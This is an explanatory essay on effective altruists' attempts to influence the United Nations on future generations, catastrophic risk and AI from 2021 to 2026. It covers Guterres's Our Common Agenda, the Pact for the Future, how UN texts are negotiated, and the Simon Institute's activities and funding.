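# Effective altruism at the United Nations: future generations, catastrophic risk and AI, 2021 to 2026

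## What were effective altruists trying to change at the United Nations?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. From 2021, a small number of researchers and advocates with links to the movement tried to get the United Nations to pay more attention to people not yet born and to disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. They focused mostly on a few documents. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published the report *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021. Three years later, governments at the Summit of the Future in New York adopted the Pact for the Future, with a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact attached. In the Compact, governments promised to create two UN bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments, and both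 now exist.

Much of the motive came from longtermism, which William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, defines as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. *Longtermism*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, rests the case on three premises: the lives of future people matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people today can affect how the long run goes. If Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years and eight billion people live in each century, about forty quadrillion people are still to come. 80,000 Hours concedes that this is speculative, but the argument requires only a reasonable chance that the future is very long.

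80,000 Hours holds that the main practical implication of longtermism is urgent work now on extinction risks, above all from advanced AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, rather than more long-term planning. At the UN, "the long term" usually means a much shorter period than longtermists have in mind. One official told the journalist Colum Lynch that a Futures Lab proposed in *Our Common Agenda* would look five to ten years ahead (Lynch 2022, *In short, longtermism has arrived*). The UN could therefore discuss the future at length without acting on the dangers that worried the advocates.

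Two terms for those dangers recur. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, for instance through a world dictatorship that nobody could remove. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but very probably not an existential one. Even governments with no interest in the far future have good reason to fear such a pandemic.

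### Why go to the UN, and why not

Lower risk benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's people considers spending $100 million on preventing a pandemic. If the benefits are spread evenly, the country receives 1 per cent of them, so if it considers only its own interest, it should pay only if the programme is worth more than $10 billion to the world. Each government reasons this way, so the world spends too little. The standard remedy is an agreement to share the cost, and the UN is the one place where nearly every government already sits. This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because it holds even if only the eight billion people now alive count.

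Longtermists add that future people have no vote and no money, and cannot bargain with anyone. That is true, but it is a weaker reason for choosing the UN in particular, because the UN's members are governments, and their ambassadors take instructions from capitals where the next election or crisis comes first. The UN could still offer a place to record commitments that outlast one government, and the preamble to its Charter already includes a pledge to save "succeeding generations" from war. World leaders also created an opening in September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, when they asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges.

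The UN, however, has very little money or power of its own. Baumann and Haug (2024), in *Financing the United Nations*, put the income of the whole UN system in 2022 at $74 billion, of which the General Assembly directly controlled about $3 billion. The equivalent budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, while the US State Department alone has $50.7 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Members also don't pay reliably, and ended 2025 owing a record $1.6 billion. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller says that cash for the regular budget would run out after August 2026 unless more dues came in. By October the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to Guterres in Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).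 Nobody could have foreseen the full extent of this in 2021, so it seems unfair to count all of it against the original decision to work there, but it does limit what any text adopted since then could achieve.

Power is even scarcer at the UN, which collects no taxes and has no army. Its largest contributor, the United States, also uses unpaid dues as leverage. GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* describes Washington's refusal to release billions of dollars unless the UN cut costs and curbed China's influence.

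The record of declarations is discouraging too. In 1993 the General Assembly reached a consensus that the Security Council needed reform, and it set up a working group. The group stalled, and new negotiations began in 2008. *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) counted 31 years of talks with no significant result. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, told Lynch that the long-term perspective was "a fascinating thing to discuss at a diplomatic dinner party", but that diplomats do not base the next morning's work on it.

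Because the costs and benefits are shared, the world needs some international arrangement for catastrophic risk. Whether the UN can supply one depends largely on what UN texts can do, which in turn depends on how governments make them.

### How a UN text comes about

The process that ended in the Pact for the Future began with *Our Common Agenda*, a report by the Secretary-General. Such reports do not commit anyone to anything. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *GA Handbook*, a guide for diplomats, explains that when the General Assembly "takes note of" a report, it acknowledges receipt without signalling approval or disapproval. Governments were warmer towards *Our Common Agenda*, which they welcomed in the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022) as "rich and substantive", though only as a basis for further consideration.

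Under that resolution of September 2022, the summit would take place on 22 and 23 September 2024, and governments would agree on the outcome document beforehand, by consensus. The President of the General Assembly would appoint two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as co-facilitators to draft the document and lead its negotiation. The Secretary-General was to support the preparations "within existing resources", which in practice means without new money.

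On 1 September 2023, governments decided that the Pact would have five chapters, one of them on youth and future generations. Advocates have a hard time later if their subject has no chapter at this stage. Governments also asked for separate pairs of co-facilitators for the Declaration and the Digital Compact, according to IISD's *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future*.

The Pact's co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, circulated a zero draft, the starting text for negotiations between governments, on 26 January 2024. It drew on consultations held the previous December, more than 80 written submissions, and nearly 500 contributions from civil society, academics and companies, according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks*. The zero draft is probably an outside group's best chance to get a phrase into the text,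 because wording already there stays unless a government objects, while a later addition needs a government to propose it.

After that, the negotiations took place mostly in private. Delegations read the draft line by line, and a working text records each country's proposed additions and deletions, with its name in square brackets. When they cannot agree on new wording, they often use "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions. The Pact had a first revision in May 2024, a second in July, a third in late August and a fourth on 13 September, according to the co-facilitators' letters listed in the United Nations' *Modalities for the Summit of the Future*. The last two went out under a "silence procedure", in which the text counts as agreed if no government objects by a deadline.

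Each round tends to soften the wording. The zero draft had governments "welcome" Guterres's decision to convene a summit every two years on the international financial system. Mwangi and colleagues found that in the final Pact, governments only noted the initiative "with appreciation".

Consensus at the UN means that nobody calls a vote, which is different from unanimity, where everyone votes the same way. Consensus gives a determined objector a lot of leverage during drafting but less at the end. On the morning of the summit, Russia proposed an amendment objecting to the Pact's adoption. The Republic of the Congo, for the African group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and won by 143 votes to seven. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

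### What a text can command

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that governments are not bound to follow, except for decisions on what members must pay into the regular and peacekeeping budgets. The search for consensus weakens the texts further. *Soft Law*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, attributes the lack of legal obligation in many of them to the vague wording states need in order to agree at all.

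The UN's own staff are in a different position, because a resolution can give them a mandate, which is a decision by member states that instructs or authorises a UN body to do something. The choice of verb matters, since "encourages Member States" doesn't oblige any government to act, while "requests the Secretary-General" creates a task for somebody in the Secretariat. Even a resolution with no instructions helps advocates, though slowly, because it adds to the stock of agreed language. The Swiss handbook notes that phrases from a resolution adopted by consensus carry more weight in the next negotiation.

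A mandate still needs money, which the UN gets mainly from two sources. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues based largely on the size of each member's economy. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China just over 20 per cent. Voluntary contributions are amounts governments choose to give, often for a particular project, and Human Rights Watch puts them at nearly three quarters of UN funding. When a draft resolution would cost more than the budget allows, the Secretariat prepares a cost statement, which the Assembly's budget committee must consider before the vote. Sponsors often try to avoid this step by writing "within available resources" into the text. A new office then has to rely on posts taken from other work or on donors, who can stop paying and have their own views on what the office should do.

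### Who was asking

It is easy to credit effective altruists with too much here, or too little, because three groups of people wanted overlapping things.

Some organisations exist because effective altruists founded them or pay most of their costs. The central one at the UN was the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, whose two founders had earlier started an effective altruism group in the city.

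Other people had personal ties to the movement but worked outside its organisations. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, advised the UN on its strategy for the future. He brought the movement's ideas to the UN, but his influence is not evidence of what the movement's organisations achieved.

Far more of the allies had roots outside effective altruism. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, nearly twenty years before the term "effective altruism" was coined. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have government bodies for foresight, the organised study of possible futures, and Wales has a future generations commissioner. Climate groups have long argued on behalf of people not yet born. The UN Foundation, a charity created with a large gift from the media owner Ted Turner in the 1990s, supports all areas of the UN's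 work.

UN officials told Lynch in December 2022 that concern for future people was in the Charter and in hundreds of resolutions, and that they owed nothing to effective altruism. They had a motive to say so, because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's richest backers, had just been indicted for fraud, but the dates of those texts mostly support them. A mention of future generations in a UN text is therefore poor evidence of effective altruist influence. Mentioning existential risk is somewhat better evidence, though campaigners against nuclear weapons were warning of human extinction decades before effective altruism existed.

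### A test of capacity

It is harder to judge whether a text gave the UN any real capacity to manage catastrophic or AI risk than to check whether governments adopted it. It helps to look at five things separately, because a body can have one without the others. The UN human rights office is a useful test case because it is well established and Human Rights Watch has published figures on its finances and work.

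| Part of the test | What counts | The UN human rights office |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A decision by member states that instructs or authorises the body to do a particular job | Strong. States created the post of High Commissioner in 1993 and have since ordered inquiries into several wars |
| Money and staff | Funds received and posts filled, whatever the budget promises | Weak. The office got $170 million from the regular budget in 2024, and many inquiry teams have 40 to 60 per cent of their planned staff |
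| Independent information | Ways of finding facts without relying on governments' own accounts | Good. Field staff and investigators collect evidence themselves |
| Authority to act | Power to take a step that matters without fresh permission | Limited. The office can investigate and publish, but cannot force a government to let investigators in |
| Evidence of use | A real case in which the body did its job, or in which somebody acted on its work | Present but falling. Staff carried out 11,000 missions in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025 |

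Human Rights Watch campaigns for this office and has an interest in showing the damage, but the mission counts come from the High Commissioner. They measure activity, not whether any government behaved better as a result.

A mandate alone achieves little, as one UN inquiry shows. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council set up an investigation into grave abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The investigation had full legal standing, but it had nobody to carry it out until it hired its first team members sixteen months later, in June 2026.

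A body meant for rare disasters may go years without an emergency, so a lack of recorded use proves little on its own. A realistic rehearsal would be some evidence of use, as would a warning that a government cited when it changed a policy.

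## How did existential risk enter the Secretary-General's 2021 report?

Governments gave Guterres a broad brief. Their 75th-anniversary declaration made twelve commitments, on subjects ranging from climate change to the UN's own finances. IISD's *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN* describes the report as his proposals for meeting those commitments. The United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021) words one of them as preparing for future crises, "including but not limited to public health crises". Governments had therefore asked for ideas about disasters other than pandemics before drafting began.

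COVID-19 made the subject hard to avoid. By Guterres's figures, the pandemic had cut world output by 3.5 per cent in 2020 and pushed another 124 million people into extreme poverty. He warned that it "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if governments didn't learn from it. He also had an example of how little early action can cost. A worldwide vaccination drive costing about $50 billion could add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025, but governments could not agree to pay for it.

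The General Assembly had also reappointed Guterres in June 2021 for a second five-year term, starting in January 2022. Secretaries-general often announce their main themes around the start of a term, as his predecessor Ban Ki-moon did with sustainable development. 80,000 Hours calls *Our Common Agenda* Guterres's plan for his second term. A programme about the future probably suited him, since he had five more years in office and would not be seeking another term.

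Almost anyone could send in ideas for the report. Guterres wrote to every ambassador in October 2020, the UN Foundation hosted breakfasts for diplomats, and the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, ran a digital consultation that drew more than 520 proposals from 147 countries. But a few officials in Guterres's office drafted the report. According to Lynch, they were led by Volker Türk, who later became the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz, 2021) names four of his colleagues.

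Existential risk entered the report partly because an outsider with an unusual idea had to persuade only a handful of officials, rather than 193 governments.

### What Guterres wrote about risk

The passages that excited longtermists are short. In the report's 131 numbered paragraphs, "existential" appears five times and "long-termism" once. Most of the text is about vaccines, social protection, climate change, education and other standard UN topics.

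The report discusses existential risk mainly in a five-paragraph section on major risks. Guterres argues that where the world fails to provide global public goods, such as peace and public health, it gets global public "bads", and that these are becoming more dangerous. Some are existential, because nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to cause its own extinction. New technologies, climate change and diseases that spread from animals to people add to the chance of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks". He wants better definitions of these categories, but thinks governments should act before they agree on them, as they sometimes do in environmental law when the possible harm is serious and the evidence incomplete.

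He also argues that preparations should work for any kind of crisis, since nobody knows which will come next. His examples include another pandemic, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event and technology "gone awry". Most effective altruists would find this list familiar. But Guterres doesn't rank the dangers, estimate their likelihood or name AI, which is near the top of 80,000 Hours' list.

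AI comes up only twice by name. Guterres mentions it with gene editing as a technology that people will have to manage over several lifetimes. Later, in a passage on the internet, he suggests that a Global Digital Compact could promote regulation of AI "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". Some effective altruists noticed the word "aligned", because AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. I'd

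 be wary of reading much into this. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres wants companies to align their practices with global goals and development banks to align their portfolios with the Paris Agreement on climate change, so this is probably ordinary UN prose. The sentence turned out to matter anyway, because the Compact later led to the two UN bodies on AI.

The phrase "existential risk" first appears in a paragraph about the internet and public trust, where Guterres writes that the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine established facts is "an existential risk to humanity". Effective altruists who summarised the report for the movement that month rightly complained that this misused the term. Disinformation could make a pandemic or a war harder to handle, and so raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, but Guterres doesn't make that argument. He seems to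 mean only that the problem is very serious. If advocates did bring the concept to the drafting team, they did not control how the team used it.

Guterres is more careful about future generations, stating that today's young people are "distinct from future generations", a distinction that UN discussions often blur. But his time horizon is mostly this century. He refers repeatedly to the 10.9 billion people due to be born by 2100, while the number of future people in 80,000 Hours' calculation is about 3.7 million times larger. He uses "long-termism" in a sentence about helping governments to plan ahead, without making the philosophical argument associated with the term.

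### The proposals

Guterres made seven proposals that bear directly on future generations or catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Intended job | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Futures Lab | Assess how major policies would affect the future, report on long-term trends and catastrophic risks, and help governments plan ahead | None cited |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Represent people due to be born over the coming century, and explore other ways for the UN to represent them | Ban Ki-moon's proposal of 2013 |
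| Repurposed Trusteeship Council | Turn an idle UN organ into a forum that acts for future generations and advises on global risks | Malta's proposal of 1995 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Specify duties to people not yet born, with a way to share good practice and monitor how governments handle long-term problems | UNESCO's declaration of 1997 |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | Give governments an assessment of major risks every five years | None cited, though existing exercises such as the International Monetary Fund's would feed into it |
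| Emergency Platform | Bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts in a complex global crisis of any kind | None cited |
| Summit of the Future | Seek agreement among governments on these and other proposals | None cited |

The Emergency Platform was the most ambitious of these in one respect, because Guterres wanted a sufficiently large crisis to trigger it automatically, under criteria that governments would agree on in advance. On the five-part test, that would have given the UN some authority to act without new permission, though only to convene people. He also suggested regular exercises, which would have produced evidence of whether the arrangements worked.

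The Futures Lab would collect and analyse the data for the risk report, a network of outside experts would contribute, and governments would receive the results every five years. Guterres hoped that decisions about managing each risk would follow, but he did not say who would make them. The arrangement could have given the UN better independent information if the Lab had enough staff and the freedom to publish findings that governments disliked.

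He gave no budget for any of the seven. The report also did not create a mandate for the ones that needed governments' agreement, such as the Declaration. He proposed holding the Summit in September 2023, after an advisory board of former leaders had studied the options. Lynch reports that governments asked for another year to consider his ideas.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance counted 69 proposals in the report and judged 17 of them, about a quarter, directly relevant to longtermist goals. That is a large share for a document covering all the UN's work. But the count is a generous measure of longtermists' influence, because a proposal can be relevant to their goals even if they had no part in it.

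### Older ideas about future generations

Several of the proposals were decades old. In 1987, a UN commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland argued that future generations do not vote and cannot challenge the decisions of people alive today. It suggested that governments consider appointing a national ombudsman for present and future generations.

Malta took the idea to the UN, proposing a Guardian for Future Generations at the Earth Summit in 1992. Steven and Francuz write that the work of the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss inspired the proposal. Three years later Malta suggested a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which had supervised territories on their way to self-government until none were left in 1994. Governments rejected this, partly because they thought it would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member of the Security Council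 can block. The same concern helped to defeat Guterres's version of the proposal.

In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. The agency warned that the very existence of humankind was under threat, and called on present generations to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". This described existential risk without using the term, more than a decade before effective altruism got its name. There is little sign that the declaration changed anything. Guterres himself concedes that earlier recognition of future generations had not necessarily led to "meaningful steps".

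Ban Ki-moon tried again in 2013 with a report on solidarity between generations, which proposed either a high commissioner or a special envoy for future generations. Governments took up neither proposal. Guterres's proposal for an envoy explicitly builds on that report.

He also pointed to national bodies as models, including future generations commissioners like the one in Wales, who advise governments and public bodies on how today's decisions will affect people later. Steven and Francuz found that governments tend to close or sideline the powerful bodies, often within an election cycle or so, and that the weak ones survive but cannot protect anybody. This is a serious problem for the whole programme, because governments would have a reason to get rid of any envoy or council with enough power to matter.

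Given this history, a Secretary-General who wanted to do something for future generations in 2021 would probably have proposed an envoy and a declaration even if effective altruism had not existed. The proposals on risk have a shorter history, but COVID-19 is an obvious alternative explanation for them, since a pandemic could easily lead someone to propose an emergency procedure without advice from philosophers. Outside advice is more likely to have affected the report's language, particularly the decision to discuss human extinction alongside more familiar crises.

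### What the advocates contributed

Toby Ord has the best-documented claim to having brought existential risk into the report. Effective altruists who wrote about the report in September 2021 said that the UN had asked him to contribute as an outside expert. By their account, he stressed that "future generations" does not simply mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Both points appear in the published text, which fits this account, although other contributors could have made them too.

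UN documents confirm part of this. The UN's *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists Ord's book *The Precipice* among the works the drafters drew on. In 2020, the UN Development Programme also published his essay *Existential risks to humanity* in its Human Development Report, a flagship UN publication, so his argument was readily available to UN officials.

But the UN's list of 38 written contributions does not include one by Ord. The UN describes the list as incomplete, and it would not cover advice given in a meeting or a phone call, so someone may still have consulted him. The list cannot show what he said or how much influence it had.

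80,000 Hours goes further, claiming in its introduction to a 2023 interview with Ord that Guterres's report referred to *The Precipice* "extensively". This looks like an exaggeration, since the report's numbered paragraphs never mention the book and it appears only once in a reference list more than ten pages long. The same list includes Ban's 2013 report, the UNESCO declaration and several other works on the rights of future generations.

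The Simon Institute made a broader claim in a review of its first year, published in 2022. It wrote that Ord and staff from two other organisations "helped introduce" the concepts of existential risk and "intergenerational global public goods" through personal contacts in Guterres's office. The organisations were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge University, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other extreme risks. The Simon Institute does not name the officials or describe what anyone sent them. It was asking effective altruists for money at the time, so it had a reason to present the UN as open to influence. But it gave the credit to other people, which makes the claim somewhat more believable.

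Neither organisation appears in the UN's acknowledgments, so these don't support the claim about them, though again, informal contacts might leave no trace. The phrase "intergenerational global public goods" is also missing from the numbered paragraphs of *Our Common Agenda*, which is more awkward for the claim. Guterres discusses global public goods at length, but that idea was already well established at the UN, and the drafters' references include a book on it from 1999. The full phrase does appear in Steven and Francuz's paper.

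That paper may be the clearest route by which Ord's ideas could have reached the drafters. Steven and Francuz wrote it as a contribution to Guterres's report, discussed it with his drafting team, and thanked Ord and ten other people for their help. They define catastrophic risks as those that could kill a tenth of the world's population and existential risks as extinction events, and they discuss the danger from AI. They also complain that researchers hardly study such questions, and say there are a thousand times more scientific publications on dung beetles than on human extinction.

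Steven and Francuz's paper and Guterres's report both use the figure of 10.9 billion future births and describe the Brundtland commission's findings in almost the same sentence. Both also call for a broader reading of "we the peoples", the Charter's opening words, to cover everyone who lives in this century. Steven and Francuz published their final version two months after Guterres published his report, so some of their wording may have come from his drafting team.

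Their paper's main argument, however, is about where future people will live. They estimate that 85 per cent of those born this century will live in Africa or Asia, and they want more investment in health, education and government there. They also argue that a smaller future generation would be better off. If poor countries develop well, about 7.2 billion people would be born by 2100, compared with 10.9 billion in the standard projection. Longtermists usually start from how many people could ever live and then ask what might prevent that, but Steven and Francuz treat extinction as one concern among many, as Guterres's report does.

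People inside the UN disagreed about what influenced the drafters. One insider told Lynch that some contributors took inspiration from *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about an agency that defends people not yet born. Another official insisted that the book had not influenced the report's main drafters and that any similarities were coincidental. This disagreement is a reason to treat outsiders' accounts of private conversations with some caution too.

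Ord probably helped get existential risk into the report, but it is fairly unlikely that he or any other effective altruist was responsible for most of the proposals. The evidence that the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute helped is much weaker, because it consists of one allied organisation's claim.

### How people received it

Effective altruists were surprised and encouraged by the report. Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals on future generations and existential risk in a single UN report. But the effective altruists who summarised the report that September warned that ambitious talk in international diplomacy usually fails to become action. They pointed out that Guterres had produced a list of broad ideas, and that governments did not yet have even a draft resolution to vote on.

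They did see two reasons for hope. UN bodies tend to last, so a small success could have long-term effects. They also thought agreement might be unusually easy, because every country cares about its own survival. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a shared interest doesn't settle who pays, as the vaccination drive had just shown.

Thomas Hale, an Oxford political scientist and one of the listed contributors, suggests in *'Our Common Agenda'* that the report's biggest effect may be to spread the idea that governments should manage problems across time as well as across borders. He later wrote about the proposed declaration with Ord and others in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). Such an effect is possible, but it would be very hard to detect, and the UNESCO declaration is a poor precedent.

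According to Lynch, some low- and middle-income countries saw the initiative as a gimmick that would repackage existing programmes and distract from rich countries' failure to pay more for development and climate action. Such countries' support mattered because they have most of the votes in the General Assembly and because, by Steven and Francuz's estimate, 71 per cent of the people born this century will be born in countries that now have low or lower-middle incomes.

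## What did the Simon Institute do, and who paid for it?

Ord advised on *Our Common Agenda*, but the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was the main group within effective altruism that followed the report's proposals through the next three years of meetings. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded the institute in March 2021, six months before Guterres published the report, so they didn't set it up to work on those proposals. Its purpose was very general, and the report gave it something specific to do.

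The two had met in 2014 as students of international relations, and a year later they started EA Geneva, the city's effective altruism group. Stauffer later studied complexity science and advised the European Commission's research centre on using evidence in policy. Seifert left university in 2016 to run EA Geneva's projects. For three years before the launch, they led a working group there on how policymaking works, and the institute grew out of it.

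### A think tank without recommendations

The founders named the institute after Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and Nobel-winning economist who also did pioneering work on AI, according to its fundraising page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Simon studied how people make decisions when they don't have the time or attention to weigh everything. Stauffer and Seifert thought UN officials were in this position. In EA Funds' *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, an early description for donors, the institute says it would help officials process the information they already had, unlike think tanks, which supply more.

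At the launch, the founders listed four changes needed for governments to protect the long-term future. The public story about progress had to include future generations, institutions had to represent them, policy agendas had to cover unlikely disasters, and officials had to get better at making decisions under uncertainty. The institute would start with officials' decision-making, to build the capacity for the other three. This plan depended on many steps, and better-trained diplomats would still take instructions from their governments.

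The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held workshops and dinners, made introductions, gave training and ran table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. It decided not to make its own policy recommendations, and to offer policy ideas only together with specialists in the subject. It did this partly out of caution and partly because, by its account, longtermists broadly agreed that they were short of robust policy ideas, especially at the international level. So in 2021 and 2022 the movement was gaining access to UN officials before it had worked out what to ask them for.

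The founders also chose to work with officials and diplomats rather than campaign publicly. They cited research on lobbying, much of it American, which found that success correlated with an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions, but not with the size of a campaign's budget. It isn't clear how well these findings apply to the UN, which has no electorate to mobilise. Success may also partly explain the connections, since advocates who win tend to acquire them.

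One effective altruist objected at the time that marches and protests had created openings for civil rights and for action on climate change. The founders replied that public pressure mostly gets policymakers to do whatever looks best at that moment, so it helps only when somebody has a finished proposal ready, and that the people who start it tend to lose control of it. Their reply seems right for a group that had no finished proposals. But neither approach produced the opening that the institute eventually used, which came from a pandemic, an anniversary and a Secretary-General starting a second term.

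They thought most of the institute's impact would come 5 to 20 years later, perhaps starting with the UN's review of its development goals for 2030. But they gave themselves 24 months, until March 2023, to show first signs of impact, after which their board would decide whether they had succeeded.

### The first year

COVID-19 disrupted the plan almost at once. The institute had designed its training to be held in person, but the UN moved its main events of 2021 online and shortened the sessions. Many diplomats would have needed security clearance to take part in the table-top exercise, a three-hour simulation of an outbreak of an engineered pathogen, and few had an afternoon to spare. The institute concluded that it would have to go where diplomats already trained instead of inviting them to its own events.

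The institute's achievements were mostly in introducing people to each other. It ran workshops with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge for more than 30 researchers and officials who worked on disarmament or disaster reduction. It interviewed 28 policy experts about how they handled risk. It brought a Cambridge researcher to speak about catastrophic biological risks at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, though turnout was limited. It also held about 33 calls with people who wanted career advice, wrote a working paper on institutions for the long-term future, and had a more technical paper on models of policy change accepted by the journal *Complexity*.

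In November 2021, biosecurity researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, came to Geneva for another meeting of the Convention. The Simon Institute arranged a dinner for them with senior people from important national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and a grantmaker who funded biosecurity work said they would have paid about $50,000 for it.

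The dinner returned seven or eight times its cost if it was worth $50,000, but that figure is one unnamed person's estimate of what the evening was worth to them, and that person belonged to the same movement as the hosts and the visiting researchers. The dinner is decent evidence that the institute could bring senior diplomats together at low cost, which is not easy for an organisation less than a year old. It does not show whether any government changed its position on biological weapons. The Simon Institute acknowledged this kind of uncertainty, calling its estimates of what would have happened without it "at best, educated guesses".

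The institute reported in its first-year review that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to hear about progress. Many also thought the usual solutions depended too much on technology and were hard to reconcile with environmental limits. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely events when most of what was already happening seemed dangerous enough, which is a reasonable question from someone who deals with floods or refugees. The standard answer is that a small chance of losing everyone can matter more than a near-certainty of a smaller loss. That persuades only people who are willing to multiply probabilities by numbers of deaths, and the institute found that many policymakers understood such reasoning less well than it had expected.

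The institute had also learned to describe its work differently to each audience, talking about security in one forum and development or human rights in another. It acknowledged that this might cause confusion. This also makes its influence harder to trace, because an intervention might succeed without any longtermist vocabulary appearing in the result.

By April 2022, when it published the review, the institute had made *Our Common Agenda* its main project. It had planned to approach the organisations working on the agenda, but they contacted it first, and Guterres's office asked it to contribute. The institute used its count of 17 relevant proposals out of 69 to argue that effective altruists should back this work quickly. It said it could use about $4 million until 2025.

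The Simon Institute also said it had won "mandates" from UN institutions and the Swiss government. These were invitations and small contracts, not mandates in the UN's sense of the word.

### The money

In its first year, the institute requested about $600,000 through six proposals to EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the movement, and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund turned down another application without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought the institute was promising but said its record was too short for a recommendation.

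Swiss institutions offered a little more. The government's international law division agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on governing existential risk, which one of the institute's board members led. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects researchers with international organisations, agreed to pay another CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise. Stauffer was working there when he co-founded the institute, so the second grant is weaker evidence of outside demand than the first. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. In April 2022 Stauffer still had another job, and the founders hoped to get enough money for him to leave it.

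The institute's finances then improved very quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recommended a grant of $381,000 in the first half of 2022. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists $820,000 as of July 2022 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The two grants came to about $1.2 million, more than two thirds of it from the Future Fund.

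FTX collapsed that November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the Future Fund, resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, without saying which. The EA Forum entry says the institute "received" the $820,000, but people often use that word for grants that a funder has only announced, so it is unclear how much had reached Geneva by November. The institute survived, so either enough of the money had arrived or other donors filled the gap.

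Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, later recommended a grant of $1,461,194 to the institute over two years. The grant was general support, which the institute could spend as it liked, but it came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money. It lists the same grant and describes the institute as working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems.

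| When | Source | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to early 2022 | EA Funds | $46,000 | About $600,000 requested |
| 2021 to early 2022 | Swiss government | CHF 50,000 | Project on governing existential risk |
| 2021 to early 2022 | Geneva Science-Policy Interface | CHF 30,000 | Pandemic exercise |
| 2021 to early 2022 | Private donors | About CHF 68,000 | |
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $381,000 | General support |
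| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | Amount paid before the collapse unclear |
| After mid-2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 | Over two years, from its AI-risk programme |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $364,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | General support |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $143,000 | Up to $138,000 more if the institute raises money elsewhere |

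Excluding the FTX money and the small sums in Swiss francs, these grants total about $2.8 million over five years, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. That is a small budget for an organisation trying to influence negotiations among 193 governments, and relying on so few funders may make it harder to win the trust of diplomats from every region.

The latest grant is also much smaller than the one before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main round of 2026, and the institute's $143,000 is about 0.2 per cent of that. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in this round and supported many of the organisations on the list, but not the institute. The fund does not publish its reasons with the figures, and the conditional pledge could nearly double the grant, so this does not show that the donors think poorly of the UN work.

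### Why funders hesitated

By the Simon Institute's account, funders were cautious in 2021 mostly because they feared the institute could do harm, not because they doubted that the UN mattered. The founders had ambitious plans to speak publicly about a subject few diplomats knew, but almost no record of doing such work carefully. A clumsy introduction to existential risk might put officials off the subject for years and make things harder for later groups.

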